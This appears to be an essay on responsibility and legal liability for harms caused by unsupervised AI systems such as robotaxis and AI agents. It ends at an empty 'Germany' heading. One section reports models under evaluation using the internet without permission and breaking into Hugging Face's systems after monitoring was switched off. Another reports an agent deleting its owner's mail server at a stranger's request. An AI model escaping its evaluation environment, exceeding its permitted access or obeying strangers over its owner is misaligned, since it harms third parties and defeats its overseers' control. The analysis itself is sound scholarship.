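Fleet B saves seven lives a year by doubling the risk to cyclists. On Lenman's principle, a cyclist could reasonably object to Fleet B, and the company could not answer by pointing to the people it had saved. Fleet A makes everyone safer, so nobody could make this objection in advance.

Suppose the company releases fleet A, and a car kills a cyclist at dusk because the software classified her as part of the background. Her family may say, correctly, that a human driver would have seen her. The company can reply, also correctly, that her risk had halved and that nobody could have known she would be one of the people killed. Neither point shows that anyone did something wrong.

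In Köhler's view, her death is an accident. Simpson and Müller agree that nobody is to blame, but unlike Köhler they call this a responsibility gap, and they think people can accept it. Sparrow argues that a weapon is unethical to use if nobody can fairly be held responsible for a death it causes in war, though he doesn't hold taxis to this standard.

Himmelreich's definition could help to settle the matter. He says there is a responsibility gap if a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. Perhaps two of fleet A's five victims stepped out so suddenly that no driver could have stopped. A human driver would have been excused for those deaths, so there is no gap. Perhaps the other three died because the software missed something that a careful driver would have noticed. In those cases there is a gap, unless the company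 is responsible.

The definition covers too much, as Himmelreich admits, because it also applies to animals. If a wild bear kills a hiker, nobody is responsible, though a human who did the same would be a murderer. Few people feel that a culprit is missing in the bear's case, but they might with the taxi, because a company decided to send it out and earns money from it. Himmelreich's argument about the commander also doesn't apply to the company, because it is limited to choices in which only deploying the weapon carries a risk of harm, and here it would have been more dangerous not to deploy the cars.

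The two sides can agree on everything the company did and knew. They disagree about whether someone should be blamed for a death that was knowingly risked for good reasons. I don't think the word "accident" settles this, since most accidents are not budgeted for. But the label "gap" doesn't show that the company did wrong, either. If the only complaint against the company is that somebody was bound to die, the same complaint applies more strongly to the human-driven taxis it replaced.

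### Blame for a risk and blame for a death

Even when someone releases a system recklessly, it is hard to say how much blame they deserve. Two friends leave a bar equally drunk and drive home by different routes. One arrives safely, and the other kills a man crossing the road. Most people would blame the second driver much more, although both made the same choice and only chance separated them. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

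Tracing makes the problem hard to avoid. If people blame the second driver only for the choice he controlled, he is no more to blame than his friend, and that seems far too little blame for a death. If they also blame him for the death, his blame depends on whether a stranger was crossing the road at that moment, which he did not control.

Himmelreich's view fits the first option, since the commander is responsible for the risk. The random killing machine makes this option look better than it is, because one of the two victims was certain to die. Suppose instead that a commander carelessly sends out a weapon that has a one in a thousand chance of bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender, and it does. Taking that risk was wrong, but much less serious than ordering the bombing, so the commander's blame may fall well short of what the dead soldiers' families want. This difference may explain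 part of the retribution gap, even when somebody is to blame.

Luck matters less when the same decision covers many cases. Imagine that a million people each release an AI agent that has a one in a thousand chance of doing serious harm. About a thousand of them will have a disaster, though they did nothing different from the other 999,000. If the developer who supplied all the agents knew the odds, it could be practically certain of those thousand disasters. It seems unfair to blame the unlucky users much more than the lucky ones, but if releasing the agent was wrong, it doesn't seem unfair to blame the developer for roughly the amount of harm it could expect.

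### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is a good test for tracing because nobody ordered the intrusion and nobody at OpenAI was watching it happen.

In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses for released models because it wanted to measure the models' cybersecurity abilities. That is not careless in itself. A carmaker may switch off a car's stability control to test its limits on a closed track, but it then relies on the track's fence and the people watching.

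OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run this monitoring on the evaluations in question. The company estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

There were also several warnings.

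| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission | The people who led the July response did not grasp how serious it was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | It fixed some faults and resumed the evaluations |
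| 11 July | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the late-June decision, drawing on the company's technical report. Most of the rest comes from OpenAI's own account.

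Tracing is usually described as going back to one decision, but here there were at least three: to start the evaluations with reduced safeguards, to let them run after the alert in June, and to resume them in July. The first was perhaps defensible, since OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain the models. The later two are harder to defend, because by then there was evidence that the models were not staying within their limits. After a system is released, its owner may keep seeing reasons to stop it, and each one the owner ignores weakens the excuse that nobody could have known.

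OpenAI has largely conceded this. It wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". According to Axios, the technical report published the same day said "could" instead of the second "should". The difference matters for blame, because saying that somebody could have acted admits only that they had the chance, not that they failed to do what was required.

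The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* traces the intrusion back in the same way. It calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. If California can prove that OpenAI knew this, the decision was reckless. The public evidence points more towards negligence, because the people who handled the outage in July were not the team that saw the warning in May, and they apparently did not know about it. A company is at fault for not passing such warnings on, but that is different from going ahead despite knowing the danger.

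OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. In its August account, OpenAI said that its own alert led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both versions, Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed the activity and stopped it on its own systems before OpenAI knew that its models were behind it.

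The outside investigation cannot establish when OpenAI first ought to have acted, because it did not cover the sighting in late May. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave the three researchers it brought in from the independent groups METR and Redwood Research only six days, and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

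A further question is which decisions to blame. OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, which directs attention to the people who built and guarded the test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the incident to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones nobody wanted them to use, when their tasks were hard. This also directs attention to the people who trained the models months earlier. Both groups may have been at fault, and one group's fault would not excuse the other group.

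A public interest law group that sued OpenAI in September made a simpler claim, that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Taken literally, this claim doesn't depend on tracing, because it would make OpenAI responsible for its agents even if every decision the company made had been sensible. It is plausible that OpenAI would owe compensation in that case, but not that it would be to blame.

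Wood's point holds for the company, since it was obvious within days whose models these were, but it is much less obvious which person to blame. The on-call staff in June made a bad decision, though perhaps a reasonable one given what they had been told. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI says it has found no others as severe. If some of those incidents came from equally poor decisions, the people who made them have escaped much of the criticism by luck, because less went wrong.

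### The owner of a single agent

Most people who release an AI agent lack the security teams, test results and weeks of warnings that OpenAI had. *Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, describes an agent that destroyed its owner's mail server at a stranger's request.

The owner released the agent, so responsibility traces back to the owner first. Whether it should stop there depends on what the owner knew. Someone who knows that an agent will obey anybody, but still lets strangers send it requests and gives it the power to delete a mail server, is at fault. But many owners would not realise that their agent might obey other people. If the developer made that the default setting and didn't mention it, the owner is more like someone who drove after unknowingly drinking spiked lemonade than like a drunk driver, and the developer is mainly to blame.

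The stranger's share of the blame depends on what they intended. A stranger who wanted the server deleted used the agent as a tool, and is as much to blame as if they had deleted it themselves. A stranger whose modest request led to a catastrophe is much less to blame, though it was still wrong to give orders to somebody else's agent.

In this case the person who released the system was also the one it harmed. A careless decision by the owner would have wronged nobody else if the server had held only the owner's mail, but it would also have wronged twenty colleagues if their mail had been there too. Neither the owner nor the stranger need have known whose mail was on the server, so the number of people with a complaint may again be a matter of luck.

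The owner could have prevented the loss without watching the agent, by keeping a backup or not letting the agent delete anything. The same is true of many small releases. When precautions are that easy, leaving the agent unsupervised may be reasonable, and the owner is instead at fault for letting it do something that nobody could undo.

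## Can someone answer for the harm without watching and without fault?

An owner who keeps a backup and doesn't let an agent delete anything has some control over the agent even while asleep. Some philosophers think this kind of control, exercised before a system acts, can support responsibility. Others don't require control over the act. They ask who owes an explanation, an apology or money for a harm, whether or not that person did anything wrong.

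### Control without a watcher

Armies often require only that an operator be somewhere "in the kill chain", the series of steps that leads to an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls this requirement too loose, because the operator often has little information or time and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. People in the political debate about autonomous weapons asked for "meaningful human control" instead, but had no detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrowed an idea from the debate about free will, which is roughly that people control what they do if they act in a way that responds to reasons.

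Their theory has two conditions, called tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. Suppose a taxi company wants its cars to avoid a street in the afternoon because children run out of a school there. The cars track this reason if they avoid the street at that time and would stop avoiding it if the school closed.

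The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. "Tracing" can also mean basing blame on an earlier choice, but this condition doesn't require that person to have made a bad choice.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains, engineers traditionally measure control by the causal link between an operator and a machine, whereas in this theory control depends mainly on how well the machine's behaviour fits the reasons of the people in charge. An empty taxi can therefore be under meaningful human control, and having somebody at the wheel does not guarantee it. Uber had not designed its software to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the Tempe car failed to track one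 of the most obvious reasons to brake.

A supervisor mostly helps a system respond to reasons that arise on the spot. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish these from more distant reasons, such as plans and values. A car may slow down for every pedestrian and still fail to track its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Somebody has to design the car to drive according to that wish, even if the owner sits behind the wheel.

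The theory is harder to apply to a system that can't be recalled. The taxi company can update its unsupervised cars if the school moves to another street, but nobody can update a program whose copies have spread. The program's behavior continues to reflect the reasons its makers had when they released it. It may therefore be under meaningful human control when it is released but not later, even if it hasn't changed.

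A system can also meet both conditions and still hurt someone. The engineers of fleet A may understand their cars thoroughly, and the cars may track all the company's reasons, including its concern for cyclists, yet the software can miss one cyclist at dusk. The theory then identifies people who had general control of the cars, but it doesn't show that any of them did something wrong. Baum and colleagues accept this, and use the theory mainly to keep risk acceptable, or to close what *The risks of autonomous machines* calls a control gap, rather than to find someone at fault.

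### Rules beforehand, inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues work out what control in advance would involve for an AI secretary that answers a researcher's mail. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having a secretary, but a glance at overall figures would miss much of what matters to the researcher. Over a week, the secretary might decline several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a late request. Because students tend to ask at short notice, most of the people it turned away would be students, which would dismay a supervisor who cares about mentoring. It might also send her unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a sensible reason for asking.

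Baum and colleagues want her to write what they call a normative agenda before the secretary starts work. It contains four kinds of instruction:

- what the secretary is for, and which purposes come first when they conflict
- what it may and may not do, with which data and which people
- what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, such as the importance of supervising students
- when it must stop and hand a decision back to her, for instance if it is unsure or the situation is new.

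The secretary then works alone. Afterwards she reads the record, compares it with the agenda and revises the agenda. She supervises the secretary only when it hands something back.

She doesn't have to think of everything at the start. Some of the agenda comes with her roles, since her university already expects confidentiality and supervising students commits her to them. She may discover other commitments only when she sees the secretary violate them.

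Baum and colleagues identify four ways this arrangement can fail and who answers for each, but the examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never tells the secretary that students matter | The researcher |
| Inspection | She doesn't read the record for two months | The researcher, or the provider if nobody could make sense of the record |
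| Translation | The system turns "protect confidential work" into a ban on the word "confidential" | The provider |
| Compliance | The system has the right instruction and sends out the manuscript anyway | The provider |

If the researcher was careless about the agenda or the record, people can blame her for negligence. If she was careful about both, but a confidential draft leaks through a kind of exchange that nothing in the record had hinted at, Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the leak. They call this strict moral answerability, using "strict" in the legal sense of not depending on fault.

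She owes an answer for what happened. She can justify it by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by conceding that it was wrong but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she can apologise, and may then be open to blame. The right to demand an answer belongs to the people whose interests she was supposed to protect, such as the neglected student or the co-author of the draft. They keep this right even if nobody can reconstruct why the secretary did what it did.

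The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid by responding to the reasons against them. If the leak was unforeseeable, the researcher had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues reply that she had none at the time but had one beforehand, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. The reply suits unsupervised systems, since nobody ever has an opportunity to prevent the harm as it happens. But it depends on describing the harm broadly, as in the case of Matthias's robot pet, because nobody could have guarded against this particular exchange, only against leaks.

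Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that their proposal only creates an illusion of control. An organisation could write an elaborate agenda, file its inspection reports and carry on exactly as before. They concede that their proposal doesn't prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to detect, because a genuine agenda contains reasons rather than a list of rules, and a genuine inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. This gives a regulator some help, but it is less useful to a student who doesn't know that a program has been declining her requests.

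The other difficulty is moral luck. Two researchers may write equally careful agendas, and only one may meet a case that neither foresaw. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal changes where luck enters but doesn't remove it. A researcher no longer depends on whether the secretary behaves well on a given day, but she does depend on whether her agenda covers what comes up. They add that luck determines which answers she can give, not whether she is answerable. In practice, it also determines whether anyone asks her for an explanation. Still, an unlucky researcher who owes an explanation is much better off than one who has to take the blame for something she couldn't foresee.

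A bigger limitation is that the proposal covers only one person overseeing one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work to cover several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with one another, or an institution in charge of a system. That leaves out taxi companies and the conference that four agents organised together. Baum and colleagues also doubt that current agents meet the technical requirements, and argue that if high-risk uses need this kind of oversight, those uses should wait until agents meet those requirements.

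### What a blameless driver owes

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own to argue that people can owe something for a harm even when they did nothing wrong. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. The lorry driver meets both conditions, because everyone who drives has an obligation to avoid hitting people.

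Kiener starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to do what it favours. If a father can't take his children to the beach today, he still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least saying sorry. The lorry driver took every precaution, but the child died, so Kiener asks what the next best thing would be for him.

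Kiener argues that the driver must not call the death bad luck and say that it has nothing to do with him. That would be callous and would add insult to the parents' loss. To avoid this, the driver has to acknowledge his part, tell them what happened from his point of view and assure them that he took care. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it. Kiener thinks strict answerability best explains what people expect from the driver, though he doesn't present the argument as a proof.

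Everybody should be kind to grieving parents, including a passer-by who saw the accident. But the parents would probably feel that the driver owes them something the passer-by doesn't, which favours Kiener's explanation over one based on kindness alone. The harder question is whether this feeling extends to people who were never on the road. The driver's lorry hit the child, whereas an engineer may have adjusted one part of a car's software two years before a crash.

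Kiener thinks people can be answerable for harm they only helped to cause. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road is clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for all of it, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, or mean that others should answer first, but it doesn't cancel the obligation.

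If so, many people can be asked to answer for a crash involving an empty taxi. Engineers, testers, safety consultants, the designers of the displays and the officials who approved the car may all have contributed to it, and all had some obligation to prevent it. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility result does not rule out this kind of responsibility, because each person answers for all of the harm and there are no shares to add up.

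Kiener's conditions are narrower in another respect. In a second version of the story, Dan's settings make the car speed up, but if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have. Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable for the crash because the backup played no part in it, though the victims would surely want to hear about the backup too. He also sets aside omissions, which matter a great deal when nobody supervises the system. A manager who took the safety drivers out of the taxis did something that contributed to the collision, but it is less clear how to judge a manager who never thought of having any.

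Having many people who could answer for a harm creates a problem, which Kiener states as a dilemma. There are too many to hold them all answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Suppose 300 people worked on fleet A, a made-up figure. If each had to answer for each of its five deaths a year, they would give 1,500 answers a year, and in nearly all of them the person would say that they had been careful and were sorry. In the example of a million users whose agents cause a thousand disasters, a development team of the same size would have to give 300,000 answers.

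These answers would not put blame on anyone, so if a responsibility gap is a gap in blame, the death of the cyclist killed by fleet A still leaves one, however many people explain themselves to her family. Kiener replies that something missing is a gap only if people need it. He thinks that once a fair practice of answering is in place, believers in the gap must show why anyone needs blame as well. His scheme still allows blame, but only when the answers reveal a fault.

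### Accepting responsibility by agreement

Somebody could also agree to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's view that neither the programmers nor the machine can fairly be blamed for what a fully autonomous weapon decides. They propose that a person of high standing, such as a president or a general, accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility because a known person takes on an unknown amount of responsibility. That person needs no causal link to a killing beyond the agreement itself. In return, she gets the prestige of her office, and praise if the weapons behave admirably.

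They compare the person who agrees to take responsibility to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what the officers do as part of the job. They admit that scapegoating also holds people responsible for harm they didn't cause, but think that consent makes this arrangement fair. An agreement made under pressure wouldn't count, and they would hold whoever applied the pressure responsible. If nobody is willing to sign, they think the weapons should not be used, so the signature is a test of how far the people in charge trust the machine.

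I don't think consent can do everything they claim it can. People can take over a debt by agreeing to it, but they can't take over guilt. If a father guarantees his son's loan and the son stops paying, the father owes the money. But if he confesses to a burglary his son committed, he still didn't do it, even if he confesses freely and knows what the sentence will be, and anyone who resents him for the burglary is making a mistake.

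Kiener, who has argued for a more modest power to take responsibility, rejects the blank check for a similar reason. He thinks blame presupposes a fault, so blaming the general is appropriate if she did something wrong and inappropriate otherwise, whether or not she signed.

The general's signature still gives the victims' families a person to approach, and it gives her a strong motive to have the weapon tested. She can also lose her job if things go badly, since people can reasonably accept that condition when they take a post. Champagne and Tonkens also mention prison as a penalty. But imprisoning someone who was careful, because she signed a form, would make her a scapegoat even though she had agreed to it.

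Much depends on who signs. Champagne and Tonkens insist on someone senior and well informed, but a company could easily ignore that and pay a junior employee to be the "responsible person" for its AI agents, with no power to change them. That employee would be agreeing by contract to be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Champagne and Tonkens consider the cynical objection that a new volunteer would appear after every disaster, and reply that people in prominent positions would learn from what happened to their predecessors. That is plausible for generals, but less so for little-known employees.

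The power Kiener defends covers explanations and apologies, and people can use it before or after a harm. He compares it to promising, which gives another person a claim that didn't exist before. Someone who takes responsibility likewise gives the victims a claim to an answer. He limits the power to people who helped to build or use the system, because a stranger who apologised for a taxi crash would puzzle or offend the family.

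There may be no volunteer, and the people with the most to explain may be the least willing. Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is easier to defend than the general's open-ended commitment because the burden is much lighter. He has since connected the idea to his dilemma about abundance. If one of the 300 people who worked on fleet A offers to speak to the family, the family can hold her answerable without singling her out unfairly, because she volunteered for a role that any of the others could have taken.

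Her offer seems to be real responsibility if she knows how the cars work, can get the company's records and has the authority to change something, because she then has a meaningful answer to give. If the company uses her apology to end the questions about its testing, the offer seems to become another form of scapegoating that protects whoever was at fault, even if she meant well.

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that people who design autonomous systems are ethically required to take responsibility for them, although they are not to blame for the harm the systems cause. The argument draws on vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for what somebody or something else has done. A mother whose child breaks a neighbour's window will usually apologise and offer to pay. She may have done nothing wrong, but the neighbour would think badly of her if she said that it was the child's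 business. Goetze calls this sort of connection between designers and their systems "moral entanglement".

Moral entanglement doesn't require control at the time of the harm, so the absence of a driver doesn't affect it, but the passage of time might. If a system keeps learning for years after its designers last worked on it, they may come to resemble the parents in Sparrow's comparison, whose children have left home. Unlike those children, however, the system has not become responsible for itself.

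### Commanders, companies and passengers

Armies already have a rule of command responsibility. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, draws on the legal scholar Neha Jain to explain its three elements:

- The superior had effective control over the subordinate.
- The superior knew of the crimes, or had reason to know.
- The superior failed to prevent or punish them.

Courts apply the doctrine more strictly to military commanders than to civilians. A commander can be responsible for negligently failing to find out, whereas a civilian must at least have disregarded a known risk.

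The superior must have had control when the subordinate acted, and an unsupervised system removes that control. If an autonomous weapon bombs a hospital while out of contact, its commander has no effective control during the attack. If she learns of the attack when the weapon returns, sends it out again without having it corrected, and it bombs a second hospital, she comes much closer to meeting all three elements for the second attack. If the weapon cannot be recalled, she never regains control. According to the blog Rethinking SLIC, another obstacle is that the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a robot without a guilty mind may be unable to commit one.

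Responsibility is easier to assign when the harm is deliberate. In one of Danaher's examples, Grace mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The law would treat the son as an innocent agent and Grace as the killer, even if she were in another room. Someone who sends out an AI agent to commit a crime is in much the same position, whether or not anybody supervises the agent.

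Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* considers extending command responsibility to the senior managers of companies that make robots, to cover harm that nobody intended. If managers knew the rule in advance, they would have a reason to fit off switches and be careful about what they release. But Danaher sees three difficulties with this proposal.

The first difficulty, which de Jong took up, is that a strict rule may be unjust and a mild one too weak. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for war crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A strict rule might also discourage companies from developing robots that would save lives, such as safer cars. Finally, the rule needs a hierarchy, but robots and AI may come from loose networks of developers in different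 countries, with no senior manager to hold responsible. This is especially serious for AI agents, since people can assemble one from parts strangers have published.

When a company is involved, it may make more sense to hold the company itself responsible. The philosopher Isaac Taylor has defended a similar view about autonomous weapons, arguing that a group can be responsible even if no individual member is. A company can keep records, explain decisions made by people who have since left, pay compensation and change its products. It can even be at fault when no employee is, for instance if each team reasonably assumes that another has tested the cars at dusk.

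People may not find collective responsibility satisfying. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks fined. Champagne and Tonkens add that a fine hurts a corporation only by hurting people with a stake in it, such as shareholders, most of whom had nothing to do with the decision. Collective responsibility can therefore provide an explanation and money but still leave a retribution gap.

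The most impersonal approach is to spread the cost over everyone who uses the machines. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed in 2015 that users of driverless cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. They didn't want to make each passenger liable for her own car's accidents, because a passenger whose car crashes took the same risk as every other passenger.

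Suppose, with invented figures, that fleet A kills five people a year over 20 million rides and that compensation is $2 million for each death. Shared among all passengers, the $10 million total comes to 50 cents a ride. If the passenger whose taxi killed someone had to pay alone, five people a year would owe $2 million each for having ordered a taxi. Strict legal liability could raise the same money from the company, which would probably pass the cost on to its passengers anyway.

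Insurance doesn't require anyone to have been at fault, in control or even near the accident, but it provides only money. The cyclist's family would be paid by people who didn't know she existed, and nobody would have to tell the family why the car failed to detect her. If nobody had to investigate, the company might not find out either.

The accounts can be combined, and the table shows what each would contribute.

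| Account | What it can deliver | Who must exist | Unsupervised system | System beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory oversight | Explanation, apology, and blame for carelessness | A user who sets the rules | Yes | Partly, since nobody can revise the rules |
| Strict answerability | Explanation and apology | Someone who contributed and had a duty to guard against the harm | Yes | Yes, if anyone can find them |
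| Blank check | Explanation, payment or loss of office, but not fitting blame | A willing senior person | Yes | Yes, if she signed before release |
| Taking responsibility | Explanation and apology | A willing person who helped to build or use the system | Yes | Yes, if someone comes forward |
| Moral entanglement | Acceptance of responsibility without blame | Known designers | Yes | Yes, though perhaps more weakly with time |
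| Command responsibility | Blame and punishment | A superior with control and reason to know | Mostly for repeated harm | No |
| Collective responsibility | Explanation, payment and blame for the group | An organisation that still exists | Yes | While the organisation lasts |
| Shared insurance | Payment | People who pay in | Yes | Yes, if the fund covers systems without a known owner |

Nearly all of these accounts work for unsupervised systems, because a known party has set the rules, built the machine or formally accepted responsibility for it. Once a system can no longer be recalled, they depend on whether that party still exists and can be identified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* mentions an agent that keeps running after its owner dies, and others whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks.

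If the owner of the AI secretary died and it kept answering her mail, she could no longer inspect the record or explain anything. Her heirs didn't set it up and wouldn't have to answer for what it had already done, but they would have a duty of their own once they knew about it and could switch it off. The developer would still be answerable for its part. If an agent's controllers are hiding, they still owe an answer, but the victims don't know whom to ask. A fund could pay the victims, as similar funds do for people injured by drivers the police never find, but the payment wouldn't explain why the agent had harmed them.

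## Whom does the law hold liable when there was no driver or operator?

Under the road accident laws of several countries, victims receive compensation even if nobody was at fault. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for cars with drivers, and have recently had to decide who should be liable when there is no driver.

Suppose an empty robotaxi hits a pedestrian on a crossing at dusk and breaks her hip because its software misclassified her as a shadow. She was crossing properly, and nobody at the taxi company was monitoring the car. Her treatment and lost wages come to 60,000 in the local currency. The law in London, Munich and San Francisco differs on whom she can claim from and what she must prove.

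### What she has to prove

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that a person or company owed her a duty of care and was careless, and that this caused an injury of a kind they could have foreseen. In a product liability claim in Europe, she has to show that the car was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than people may reasonably expect, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Where there is strict liability for the accident itself, she only has to show that the car caused her injury.

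Negligence is usually the hardest of these to prove. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In symbols, the test is B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a better camera costs $400 a car and lasts five years, and that the average injury costs $500,000. If the camera would prevent an injury each year in one car out of 10,000, it saves an expected $50 a year, or $250 over its life, and the company can leave it out without being negligent. If it would prevent an injury each year in one car out of 5,000, it saves $500 over its life, and leaving it out is negligent. Before the cars have driven much on real streets, nobody may know which rate is right. A court then has to decide what estimate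 the company should have made.

Courts also require a harm to be foreseeable in less detail than some philosophers do. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a lamp exploded and burned a boy. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that somebody might foreseeably get burned. On that approach, it hardly matters that nobody predicted the taxi's mistake about a shadow, because anyone who sends out cars can foresee that one may hit a pedestrian.

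AI agents cause more difficulty because they can do unexpected kinds of harm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the user sets an agent's goal while the agent chooses the means. Developers know their models' weaknesses and users know how they will use the models, but neither knows both. An injury may therefore have been unforeseeable to each of them even though they could have predicted it by pooling what they knew.

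Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. This rule doesn't extend to AI agents, because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person who can commit one. A draft statement on harm caused by AI, published in January 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, also starts from the premise that AI systems are not legal persons. On that view, someone injured in England has to find a human being or company that was careless, or some other ground of liability. The taskforce's statements don't bind judges, although an English court relied on its earlier one about cryptoassets.

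### Britain

In London, the taxi that hit her would almost certainly have someone at the wheel. No European city had a fully driverless passenger service by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Britain opened a permit scheme for such services on 15 May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the first stage. Uber and Wayve licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles instead, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. These vehicles must have a licensed driver, who stays legally responsible for the whole journey.

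If the taxi were empty, the pedestrian could claim from its insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Its section *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle* has been in force since April 2021 and covers deaths, injuries and most damage to property. The insurer cannot rely on the policy's terms to avoid paying, and anyone else who is liable remains so.

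However, the 2018 Act covers only vehicles on a list kept by the Secretary of State. If an empty taxi were not on the list, the pedestrian might have to prove negligence or a defect, as somebody hit by a taxi with a safety driver would.

Parliament has also passed a much fuller scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under Part 1, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings so as to intervene immediately. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can travel this way safely and legally. It must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

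Two organisations take on most of the driver's duties. The authorised self-driving entity has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle still meets the test. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems during the journey. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* raises the question of who was responsible for checking a delivery van that sets out with mud on one of its sensors. With no driver to wipe the sensor, the companies have to settle in advance whose job that is.

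The pedestrian's accident would probably involve both organisations. The self-driving entity would have to explain why the software mistook her for a shadow, and the operator would have to explain how long it took to notice that its car had hit her. Neither role requires anyone to watch the car closely enough to brake in time.

Some authorised cars will carry a person who can take over, whom the 2024 Act calls the user-in-charge. Under Part 2, this person is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself. They lose this protection a set period after the car demands that they take over. The period must be long enough for them to prepare, and the car must still deal safely with someone who fails to respond. If the car doesn't, and that leads to what would otherwise be an offence, the user-in-charge keeps the protection.

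This rule is sensible where supervision is only nominal, but it would not protect a safety driver like Rafaela Vasquez, because it covers only vehicles the government has authorised to drive without anyone watching.

None of this helps pedestrians yet, because the official text of the 2024 Act, updated to 12 June 2026, still labels Part 1 "prospective", meaning that it is not in force. The protection for users-in-charge depends on authorised vehicles, so nobody can benefit from it until Part 1 takes effect. The government published draft safety principles in June 2026, but according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the rest of the framework had not appeared by 24 September. Anthony Gold Solicitors report that the full set of regulations is planned for late 2027.

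### Germany

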